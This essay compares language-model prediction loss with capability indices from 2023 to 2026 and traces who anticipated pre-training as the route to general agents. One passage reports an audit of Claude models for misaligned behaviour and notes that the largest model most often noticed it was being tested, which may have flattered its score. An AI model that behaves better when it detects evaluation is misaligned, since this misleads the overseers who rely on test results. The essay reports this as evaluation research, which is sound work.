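Kaplan compared the losses with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese AI news site 机器之心 (Synced), gives his figures in detail. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives separate scores for the same models, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150.

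| Model | Loss of base model | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |

The two companies measured loss on different text and in different units, so the OpenAI losses can't be compared with the Claude ones. Among OpenAI's models, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o at nearly the same loss, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than GPT-4o but scored only 10 points higher, below the reasoning models o1 and o3. The order is the same on both indices, although Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for o1 and GPT-4.5 almost overlap.

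*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. Equal loss does not guarantee equal base models, but Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found that transformers of different sizes with the same loss performed equally well on various tasks when data, tokens and design were held fixed. That makes a hidden difference in pre-training a less likely explanation for the 22-point difference. A more serious problem with crediting reinforcement learning is that o1 and o3 write thousands of tokens before they answer, which takes a great deal of computation that GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 didn't use. Reinforcement learning taught o1 and o3 to use this extra computation well, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the gain came from the training itself.

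The comparison also lacks a model that combines GPT-4.5's base with o3's later training. Without one, nobody can tell whether the two gains would simply add together or whether a better predictor would improve more from the same reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's experience with Qwen suggests that a better predictor would improve more.

Pachocki instead concludes from the losses of OpenAI's models that the many techniques AI developers use are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he notes that reasoning in writing does not lower a model's perplexity, and that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model whose loss was about 0.76, after years of reinforcement learning on base models with losses near 0.90 had not produced such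 results.

This is decent evidence that better prediction makes more abilities possible, but it doesn't prove that prediction was the cause, because the model at 0.76 had also had more reinforcement learning than its predecessors. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but as Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, nobody predicted which abilities would appear at the earlier levels.

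Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pre-training. He objects that it gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A low loss indicates roughly the least a model can do, and later training may add much more, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than it may seem. The table shows that later training can add many points to a fixed predictor. It doesn't show whether those points come from new skills or better use of old ones, and "harnessing" could describe either.

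### Why loss fell faster in 2026

The prediction loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that GPT-5.2, though almost three years newer, was little better at prediction than GPT-4. Yet GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 125.8 for GPT-4. Mowshowitz concludes that, with the exception of the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

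Then the loss dropped to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. Cotra and Denain, who work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, say the loss began falling about seven times as fast in February 2026. 机器之心 reports that the plausible range for this speedup is about four to ten times, and that METR found no comparable acceleration in the capabilities index.

Prediction improved much faster, but measured ability did not follow. The way prediction was measured may be part of the reason. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI's held-out text is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI also changed its tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Larger tokens usually raise the loss per token, so the change may have hidden some progress in 2024, but it would not explain a sudden fall in loss in 2026.

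The held-out text is also code. Recent models train on more code than older ones did, so their loss might have fallen faster on code than on other text. Ivanov tested this possibility in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), using open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text were strongly correlated, and his results changed little depending on which one he used.

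The jump may also have been real but a one-time event. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, the company solved its problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated and used computing power it had been unable to exploit. The fast decline would then reflect a backlog rather than a new long-term rate. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but considers it the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

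METR researchers suggested a further explanation on 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models differ in how well they use many output tokens, but loss measures only how well they predict a single token. Two models can therefore differ a lot in loss but less in what they achieve after long reasoning, or the reverse. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that received less review than its usual reports.

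The best score on the capabilities index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024, that this was an acceleration by OpenAI in particular. Anthropic's models showed a similar one only in late 2025. Many people attributed the later acceleration to AI agents helping with research, but it may have happened because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI. The data are sparse, but a technique that each company adopted once explains the two similar jumps more easily than a general speed-up of the field does.

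### Progress at a fixed loss

To estimate how much progress happens outside pre-training, Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and about a trillion parameters. He measured how well each one's base model predicted text written after all of them had finished training, and fitted a straight-line formula:

$$\text{ECI}=a+b\,(\text{loss of base model})+c\,(\text{release date})$$

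ECI is the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The coefficient c is the yearly ECI gain among models whose base models predict equally well. It was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%).

The 52% covers all progress at a fixed loss, which includes distillation, better fine-tuning data and longer reasoning as well as reinforcement learning. It may also include improvements to pre-training that don't lower the average loss, such as those behind the pairs of models with equal loss and unequal transfer. The 52% and 48% therefore don't measure the separate contributions of reinforcement learning and pre-training. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, particularly if developers had to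 rely on post-training alone.

Ability does not always rise in proportion to the fall in loss. In Anthropic's figures for 2026, the loss fell by 0.002 from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and by 0.011 from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, but the index rose by nearly the same amount each time, 4.7 points and then 4.8.

Ivanov's formula also adds the same number of points for later training whatever the base model. DeepSeek's results with Qwen are evidence against this, as is some early evidence about behaviour. According to 机器之心, Anthropic post-trained four Claude models of different sizes in the same period, then audited them for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with their developers' intentions. The score, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan takes this as a sign that models with stronger pre-training generalise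 better from post-training. He also warns that Fable 5.2 was the model most likely to notice it was being tested, which could have improved its score.

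## Was pre-training anticipated as the answer to narrow agents?

By 2026 the leading developers all built agents in the same order. They first taught a network to predict text and then rewarded it for results. The order now looks obvious, and several people recall having seen it coming. But someone who expected pre-training to work could have believed any of four things, each bolder than the last:

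1. Unlabelled data will give networks features that make later tasks easier to learn.
2. Predicting text is a path to general intelligence, or a good measure of it.
3. Enlarging a text predictor will, by itself, enable it to do tasks that nobody trained it to do.
4. A pre-trained predictor is what narrow agents lack.

Only the last is a forecast about agents, and a person could believe the first three without it.

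The evidence also varies in quality. Dated publications are the best, because they were written before anyone knew the outcome. The way a laboratory divided up its computers is the next best. It is hard to fake, though a laboratory may devote many computers to a project because it makes a good demonstration. Recollections are the weakest, because people who know the outcome tend to remember their predictions as more accurate than they were.

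### Features from unlabelled data

In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a stack of recurrent networks that he called a history compressor. The bottom network learned to predict the next item in a sequence and passed an item up to the next network only when it had failed to predict it, because a predictable item carries no new information. The upper network therefore received a much shorter sequence. In one test the system had to remember a symbol across 20 predictable ones. That gap was too long for an ordinary recurrent network of the time, but it was much shorter for the upper network, which received few of the predictable symbols.

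Schmidhuber now presents this work as the origin of the "P" in GPT, which stands for "pre-trained". He was the first to propose that predicting unlabelled data can make a later task easier. But his sequences were artificial, and nothing in the experiment suggested that one predictor might help with many unrelated tasks.

By 2015 the hope was widespread. In a review of deep learning in *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton wrote that "we expect unsupervised learning to become far more important in the longer term". They reasoned that people and animals discover how the world works mostly by observing it. For language, they expected progress from networks that learned to attend to one part of a text at a time, which proved a good guess when the transformer, a network built on attention, appeared two years later. They did not say that predicting text would produce general ability. Their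 view of unsupervised learning was a long-term expectation, not a plan the field was following. A year later, Bengio and his co-authors wrote in their textbook that unsupervised pre-training had been largely abandoned outside language. LeCun made the same bet in his cake analogy of December 2016, mainly with video in mind.

Radford held this view before he worked on text. *The Research Path to GPT-4, Part 1*, a blog post that follows his papers in order, begins with a November 2015 network that learned to generate images. Radford and his co-authors reused part of it to classify other images, and noted that the supply of unlabelled pictures and videos was practically unlimited. The post argues that next-token prediction also began as a way to learn features, and that researchers discovered its wider use gradually and partly by accident. The papers support this reading. Radford's team studied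 the sentiment neuron as a feature for a classifier and treated the network's ability to write reviews as a side interest.

### Text prediction as a test of intelligence

The computer scientist Matt Mahoney proposed in 1999 that text compression could serve as a test for artificial intelligence. Suppose a program knows how probable every possible conversation is. Given a question q, it can then work out how probable each answer a is:

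$$P(a\mid q)=\frac{P(qa)}{P(q)}$$

If a perfect predictor of human conversation picks answers with the probabilities it predicts, an interrogator can't tell it from the people whose conversations it models. It would therefore pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in written conversation. Compression is also easier to measure than a judge's impression. In 2006 Marcus Hutter, who worked with Legg to define universal intelligence, offered 50,000 euros for programs that compressed 100 million characters of Wikipedia better than the previous record.

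This is a clear, early statement that predicting text measures intelligence, but it was a poor guide to how anyone would build an intelligent predictor. The prize rules counted the size of the program and limited its memory and running time, so contestants had every reason to look for clever small programs instead of building a huge network. GPT-2's weights take up about 6 gigabytes in their original form, some sixty times the size of the file.

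Collobert, Weston and their co-authors came close to the same thought in their 2011 paper on word vectors. By Shannon's estimate, people guessing the next letter of English need at best 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, and a simple statistical model had reached 1.46. The paper asked whether a machine could learn grammar and the nature of the world by closing the remaining gap of 0.2 bits. Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, quotes the question as an early form of the case for pre-training. But Collobert and his colleagues doubted the idea, arguing that common phrases dominate the average loss, so a rare but grammatical phrase hardly affects it. They instead trained their network to rank genuine text above altered text. This was a reasonable choice, since nobody had yet shown that enough data and computation could overcome the problem.

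### What OpenAI planned

OpenAI built the GPT models, so its early plans should contain the strongest signs of foresight. It published two statements of intent in June 2016. One was a post on generative models, which learn to produce data like their training data. In it, Karpathy and his co-authors called these models one of the most promising ways to give computers an understanding of the world. They made the compression argument, that a network much smaller than its training data can't store everything and so has to find the essence of the data. But none of the five projects they described was about text. Three concerned methods for generating images, and two applied generative models to reinforcement learning.

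The other statement, "OpenAI technical goals", set three research targets besides measuring progress: a household robot, an agent that understands natural language, and a single agent that can play a wide variety of games. Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who signed it, wrote that learning games quickly would require advances in generative models as well as reinforcement learning. This comes close to saying that agents lack a pre-trained predictor. But they listed language and games as separate goals, and expected language to need new learning algorithms.

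Emails from Musk's legal dispute with OpenAI show what its founders privately told Musk, their main backer. OpenAI (2024) published many of them in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, and *OpenAI Email Archives* combines these with others from the court case. In February 2016 Sutskever listed unsupervised learning and transfer learning among the problems still to be solved before human-level AI, and added that "we're also doing pretty badly with language right now". He treated the first two as separate problems, and it later came as a surprise that progress on unsupervised learning also improved transfer a good deal.

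In June 2017, two months after the sentiment neuron paper, Sutskever sent Musk the first of a series of progress reports. Under the heading "Rapid learning of new games", which is the narrow-agent problem, he wrote that the team had some baselines but "fundamentally, we're not where we want to be". Under another heading, "Self play as a key path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), he explained that an agent playing against copies of itself always faces an opponent of its own strength, so the challenge grows without limit while the rules stay simple. Language appears in the report only as something that simulated agents might invent among themselves.

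A month later Sutskever described two abilities that AI systems lacked. They could not use their understanding of one thing to learn another, for example by learning to count, then to multiply, then to solve word problems, and they could not cope with situations unlike their training. GPT-3 began to show both abilities three years later. Sutskever expected researchers to find the missing algorithm within a few years by experimenting "in a competitive multiagent simulation". His next report covered a robot hand, Dota, wrestling robots and images that fool classifiers, and did not mention a language model.

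In January 2018, five months before GPT-1, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI had a "credible path" to its goal on the software side, and that path was again self-play. He named AlphaZero and OpenAI's Dota player as the two major demonstrations of the previous five years and listed eight further breakthroughs by various laboratories, but not the sentiment neuron. Altman's update of December 2018, two months before GPT-2, finally mentioned "fast progress on language", after plans for Dota and the robot hand. He hoped for short stories and a good dialogue bot within a year. He also hoped that unsupervised learning would lead to models that could do hard things, such as an image classifier that never makes a mistake a person wouldn't.

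These emails are strong evidence because they predate the outcome and their writers did not expect to publish them. They are biased, however, because Musk wanted spectacular results, and a victory over a Dota champion is easier to show a backer than a lower loss. OpenAI also chose which emails to publish and blacked out some passages, including one directly after Altman's remarks about language.

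OpenAI's use of computers supports the same conclusion. In July 2017 it had about 600 graphics processors, while the network with the sentiment neuron had needed four. A petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. GPT-1 took about 1 petaflop/s-day and OpenAI Five about 770. GPT-3 took 3,640, a huge increase for a language model, but *The Scaling Hypothesis* points out that this was only twice the estimate for AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind had trained in 2017. So a rich laboratory could have afforded a very large text predictor several years earlier, if it had believed in one. The figures show that OpenAI was ready to scale up its Dota project before GPT, but they don't measure how much more promising it thought Dota was, since a small experiment was a sensible way to start.

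### The belief that scale would be enough

Sutskever was confident early on in large networks, but not particularly in unlabelled text. While still at Google, he said in an interview for the O'Reilly book *The Future of Machine Intelligence* that someone who trains a very large and deep network on a lot of data "will almost necessarily succeed". He traced this conviction to his work with James Martens on a better training algorithm. In *Ilya Sutskever: Deep Learning* (2020), a conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said the decisive moment came in 2010, when Martens trained a ten-layer network from scratch "without pre training". His belief in scale thus began with a result that made Hinton's layer-by-layer pre-training look unnecessary. The lesson he drew then was to train a big network on lots of labelled examples.

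Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, wrote an internal memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In *Dario Amodei*, a 2026 interview with Patel, he says the memo argued that clever techniques matter little and that about seven things matter a lot. These include computation, the quantity and breadth of data, the length of training, and an objective that keeps working as everything else grows, such as predicting text or earning reward. He says the memo "wasn't about the scaling of language models in particular", and that OpenAI was also working on robotics and games at the time.

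If this account is right, Amodei expected scale to matter before most people did, but he didn't single out text prediction. The memo's date is also uncertain, because he places it in 2017 but says that GPT-1 had just come out, which would make it mid-2018. He also remembers GPT-1's training text as fan fiction, whereas the paper describes unpublished books. Both slips are minor, but they show why a recollection can't establish who thought what in which year.

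Amodei remembers changing his mind between GPT-1 and GPT-2. Given a list of house sizes and prices, the model would continue the pattern, performing a crude linear regression that nobody had taught it. He estimates that he was still only about 50% confident in 2019.

The GPT-2 paper of February 2019 was the first publication to make the third claim and support it with results. Kaplan and colleagues added their scaling laws in January 2020. By then the third claim was a real forecast at OpenAI, which spent heavily on GPT-3 expecting it to hold.

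Branwen, an independent writer, made the boldest public version of the case in May 2020, just after GPT-3 appeared. His "strong scaling hypothesis" holds that more sophisticated behaviour emerges as developers enlarge a simple network, because the easiest way to predict everything is eventually to understand it. He acknowledged that he had long found the argument for pre-training logically sound but unconvincing, like a magic trick. As far as anyone could tell, pre-training might have needed more text than exists or an entirely different architecture. He had also expected the gains to tail off at around 100 billion parameters, until he saw that they hadn't.

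### Who applied the idea to agents

One precursor of the fourth claim is a program that S. R. K. Branavan, David Silver and Regina Barzilay built in 2011. It played the strategy game Civilization II while learning to use the game's manual, and its win rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of a version without the text. This is an unexpected source, because Silver now wants an agent to learn without human data. But a manual helps with only one game, and a separate program had to learn to read it from that game's results.

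Schmidhuber's "On Learning to Think" described a more general design in November 2015. One network learns to predict everything the agent observes. A second network, trained by reward, learns to query the first and use what it finds. This is roughly an agent with a pre-trained predictor, and it extends Schmidhuber's own designs from 1990. Unlike the predictors that came later, this one learns mostly from the agent's own experience, so it predicts poorly when the agent has seen little.

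The clearest early statement about text and agents is "A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language", which Jelena Luketina and colleagues published in June 2019. They argued that agents need to exploit the structure of the world and transfer it to new tasks, and that recent language models could acquire knowledge of the world from text and supply it to a system that makes decisions. They concluded that the time was right to combine the two. This is effectively the fourth claim, made a year before GPT-3 and more than two years before WebGPT. They called for research but did not estimate how well the combination would work. The paper also appeared after GPT-2 and BERT, when part of the answer was already visible.

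Branwen went further in 2020. He wrote that learning from raw data had long been one of deep learning's weakest areas and had held back reinforcement learning and robotics. He argued that large unsupervised models could now be "plugged into" other systems to give them an understanding of the world. He also asked whether GPT-3 might lead to a far larger model, trained on text, images and robot data, that would serve as the backbone of an agent that learned thousands of tasks such as coding. In 2025 he added a note answering, "Roughly, yes". He has edited the page repeatedly since 2020, so not every sentence can be dated safely, but the argument as a whole dates from that time.

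Four months after Branwen, the AI safety researcher Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, distinguished two routes to general AI. On the task-based route, developers train a system on each task it must do. On the generalisation-based route, a system can do new tasks with little or no specific training because of what it learned elsewhere. He gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 as possible examples of the second route. His argument for taking it seriously applies directly to agents. Nobody can train an AI to run a company by letting it run thousands of companies badly, so it would need skills learned elsewhere. Ngo did not claim that predicting text would be sufficient. His distinction was valuable because it attributed narrowness to training when many critics still blamed the network's structure.

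### What other researchers expected

Mikolov had created word2vec, so he knew how much a network could learn from raw text. Yet in November 2015 he, Armand Joulin and Marco Baroni, all then at Facebook, proposed a different plan in "A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence". A learner would live in a simulated world and exchange messages with an artificial teacher, which would set it tasks, starting with simple commands and growing harder, and reward it for completing them. The learner would talk to people and read the internet only after mastering the basics. Language was central to this plan, but the approach that succeeded used the reverse order, training on internet text first and on specific tasks afterwards.

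In a 2017 review, "Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence", DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and three colleagues listed what artificial agents still lacked, including efficient learning, transfer between tasks, and the ability to plan by imagining the future. They diagnosed narrowness well, and for remedies they turned to memory systems, world models and other ideas from neuroscience. Branwen thinks DeepMind did not build GPT-3 because it believed in a weaker hypothesis, that each module of the brain needs its own algorithm before it can benefit from scale. That is an outsider's reading, but it fits the review.

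Few surveys of experts asked which methods would lead to human-level AI. In one that did, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and let them choose any number of approaches that might contribute most. About 48% chose cognitive science, 42% integrated cognitive architectures, 40% artificial neural networks and 36% large datasets. Respondents could not choose text prediction because no option corresponded to it, and its omission is mild evidence that the survey's designers did not anticipate it as a route to human-level AI.

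*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a May and June 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, answered by 352 people, or 21% of those contacted. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. They expected machines to reach human level at translation in 2024, high-school essays in 2026, truck driving in 2027, retail sales in 2031 and writing a bestselling book in 2049. When asked about whole occupations, they expected surgeons' work to be automated in 31 to 46 years and AI researchers' work in 80 to 124, depending on where the respondents had studied.

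Grace and her colleagues asked about dates, not pre-training, so their results can't show who expected which method to work. But respondents predicted that driving and selling would be automated early and open-ended writing and research late, as one might expect if engineers had to automate each job separately. With a single model trained on text, writing and programming are instead among the first things to improve. The late date for researchers may also reflect how people feel about their own jobs.

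GPT-2 did little to change these expectations. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the same field in late 2019, and respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Researchers contacted for the first time held much the same views as those surveyed in 2016, although forecasts for several nearer milestones had moved earlier.

The best evidence on scale is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed people who study language processing in May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3. Only 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, given the computation and data that could exist this century. On average, respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree. About half thought that some problems would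 require built-in linguistic structure (50%) or strong assumptions designed by experts (51%), and 72% said that the field focused too much on scale.

The other 83% were not necessarily wrong, because "practically any important problem" is a far stronger claim than that a bigger predictor will do many untrained tasks, and 57% of the same people agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards AGI. The sample was also small, with 327 active researchers out of about 6,300, and Americans were overrepresented. Still, it is hard to argue that specialists had foreseen the power of scale in 2016 when most of them doubted in 2022 that it would reach so far. Many later remembered this as the prevailing view, perhaps because 47% were thought to hold it when only 17% did.

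### Recollections

Karpathy was at OpenAI in its first years. In *Andrej Karpathy*, an October 2025 interview with Patel, he called the field's focus on games "a misstep" that the early OpenAI shared. He says he always doubted that games would lead to general AI and wanted an agent that could do work like an accountant's. His own project, part of Universe, therefore had agents operate web pages. He now thinks it was "way too early" because the agents lacked the representational power that comes from pre-training. "You have to get the language model first," he told Patel. Yao's essay of the same year gives much the same explanation.

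Karpathy's account is credible partly because he admits a mistake. He says he had the right goal but took the steps in the wrong order, and the World of Bits experiments support him on both points. But his account is also evidence against anyone having foreseen the role of pre-training in 2016. He was one of the people best placed to connect generative models with web agents, and he wrote about both within a year, but he did not build his web agents on a generative model.

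Hassabis made a similar admission to Patel in February 2024. He called large language models almost unreasonably effective and said he was surprised that they had acquired some grasp of the physical world from text. He added that five or ten years earlier he would have said that learning abstract concepts might need another algorithmic breakthrough, perhaps one closer to how the brain works. His recollection matches the review he co-wrote in 2017, which is a good reason to believe it.

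His co-founder Shane Legg has a better record on timing. At the end of 2011 he published a forecast for human-level AI centred on 2028, and he has kept to roughly that date since. He based it largely on the growth of computation and data, which he could do without knowing which method would use them. The forecast is therefore evidence that he believed in scale generally, but little evidence that he anticipated pre-training.

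In October 2022 Sutskever told Greenberg (2022), in *What, if anything, do AIs understand?*, that GPT-3 had faced three obstacles five years earlier: researchers lacked enough computation, lacked a network design that could use it, and had yet to realise that the project was a good idea. He attributes the third to psychology, because people who work closely with a system feel its limitations so keenly that they can't imagine a larger version without them. The explanation is plausible, but his own emails from 2017 show that he too was looking elsewhere for the missing ideas.

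### Foresight, luck and a portfolio of bets

A fair test of Sutskever's foresight has to include the forecasts that failed. In the three progress emails of June and July 2017, he made nine predictions about abilities with a deadline. Two came true on time. OpenAI's bot beat the best human players of one-against-one Dota within a month of his second forecast about it, and there were arguably convincing chatbots by July 2020. The other seven were late or wrong. His first Dota forecast was a month too early. Within three years, AI had not "completely solved" robotics, solved a long-standing open theorem or consistently won programming contests, though it later did the last two. The robot hand missed its six-month target for a difficult trick, and it solved a real Rubik's cube two years after the promised date. OpenAI did not "completely solve" the problem of images that fool classifiers by the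 end of August 2017, and the problem is still not completely solved.

Confidence was common at OpenAI, so one correct conviction among many doesn't prove much. The same applies to the wider field. Between 2015 and 2018, serious researchers proposed a simulated teacher, a household robot, one agent for all games, self-play, video prediction, brain-like modules and hybrids with symbolic programs as the way forward. None of these produced the first broadly capable agents, though some may yet succeed, and training on reward returned as the second stage of training. With so many proposals, anyone who searches old documents for the method that succeeded will find someone who predicted it, and that would also be true if a different method had succeeded.

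Laboratories also spread their bets. Suppose one runs five independent projects, each with a 20% chance of a breakthrough. The chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-0.2)^5\approx 0.67$$

A lab that backs enough different projects is more likely than not to have a success, even if its directors have no idea which project will deliver it. In 2017 OpenAI looked much like this, with robots, Dota, generative models and a small language project side by side. Spreading its bets was wise, but it didn't require knowing which one would work. By 2020 OpenAI had published a prediction of how loss would fall with scale, and had then spent thousands of petaflop/s-days on one model. It did foresee the effect of scale, but much less far in advance than later accounts suggest.

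Amodei's 50% deserves credit on the same grounds. Forecasters can be scored like language models, by their surprisal at what happened. If most researchers in 2019 gave the success of scaling a 5% chance (an invented figure, since nobody polled them), their surprisal was 4.3 bits and Amodei's was 1 bit. He did much better than they did without having been sure, but a single event is very little evidence of how well someone forecasts.

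Even the successful forecasts were about a model's loss, not what it would be able to do. Branwen asked in 2020 whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's new abilities would appear where they did, and answered, "Not that I know of." He wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second appears to be in nats. In the same unit, the fall is about a quarter. He didn't know what a further drop of 30% would bring, and knew of nobody who did. He also wrongly thought GPT-3 was unlikely to make many organisations change their research philosophy, let alone start an arms race.

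In November 2026, still nobody had turned a scaling law into a dated list of abilities, for agents or for anything else. In his remark about OpenAI's training losses, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would fall where.

### The record by date

The ratings below show how strongly each item supports the claim beside it. Entries marked "against" are evidence that their authors expected a different route.

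| Date | Source | Claim | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | Schmidhuber's history compressor | Unlabelled data give useful features | Strong: published, with an experiment |
| 1999, 2006 | Mahoney's compression test and the Hutter Prize | Predicting text measures intelligence | Strong, though the prize rules discouraged large models |
| 2011 | Collobert, Weston and co-authors | Predicting text teaches grammar and facts about the world | Weak: they raised the idea, then chose another objective |
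| May 2015 | LeCun, Bengio and Hinton's review | Unlabelled data give useful features | Moderate: a long-term hope |
| Nov 2015 | Schmidhuber's "On Learning to Think" | Agents lack a pre-trained predictor | Moderate: the predictor learns mainly from the agent's own experience |
| Nov 2015 | Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni's roadmap | Against: a teacher and rewards come first | Strong |
| 2016 | Sutskever's O'Reilly interview | Large networks succeed with enough data | Weak for text prediction |
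| June 2016 | OpenAI's two posts | Generative models help agents | Moderate: no role for text |
| 2017–18 | OpenAI's emails | Against: self-play is the path | Strong: private and dated |
| 2017 or 2018 | Amodei's memo | Scale is enough | Weak to moderate: known from later accounts, and not specific to text |
| Feb 2019 | GPT-2 paper | Scale is enough for untrained tasks | Strong: published, with results |
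| June 2019 | Luketina and colleagues' survey | Agents lack knowledge from text | Strong on the idea, without a forecast of how well it would work |
| May 2020 | Branwen | Scale is enough, and agents need such models | Strong for what came later, but written after GPT-3 |
| Sept 2020 | Ngo | General ability can come from training on other tasks | Moderate: text prediction is one example |
| June 2022 | Michael and colleagues | Against: 17% thought scale could solve nearly everything | Moderate: a very strong statement and a small sample |
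| Feb 2024 | Hassabis to Patel | Against: he had expected to need another breakthrough | Moderate: a recollection that matches his 2017 review |
| Oct 2025 | Karpathy to Patel | Agents needed the language model first | Weak as evidence of foresight: a recollection |
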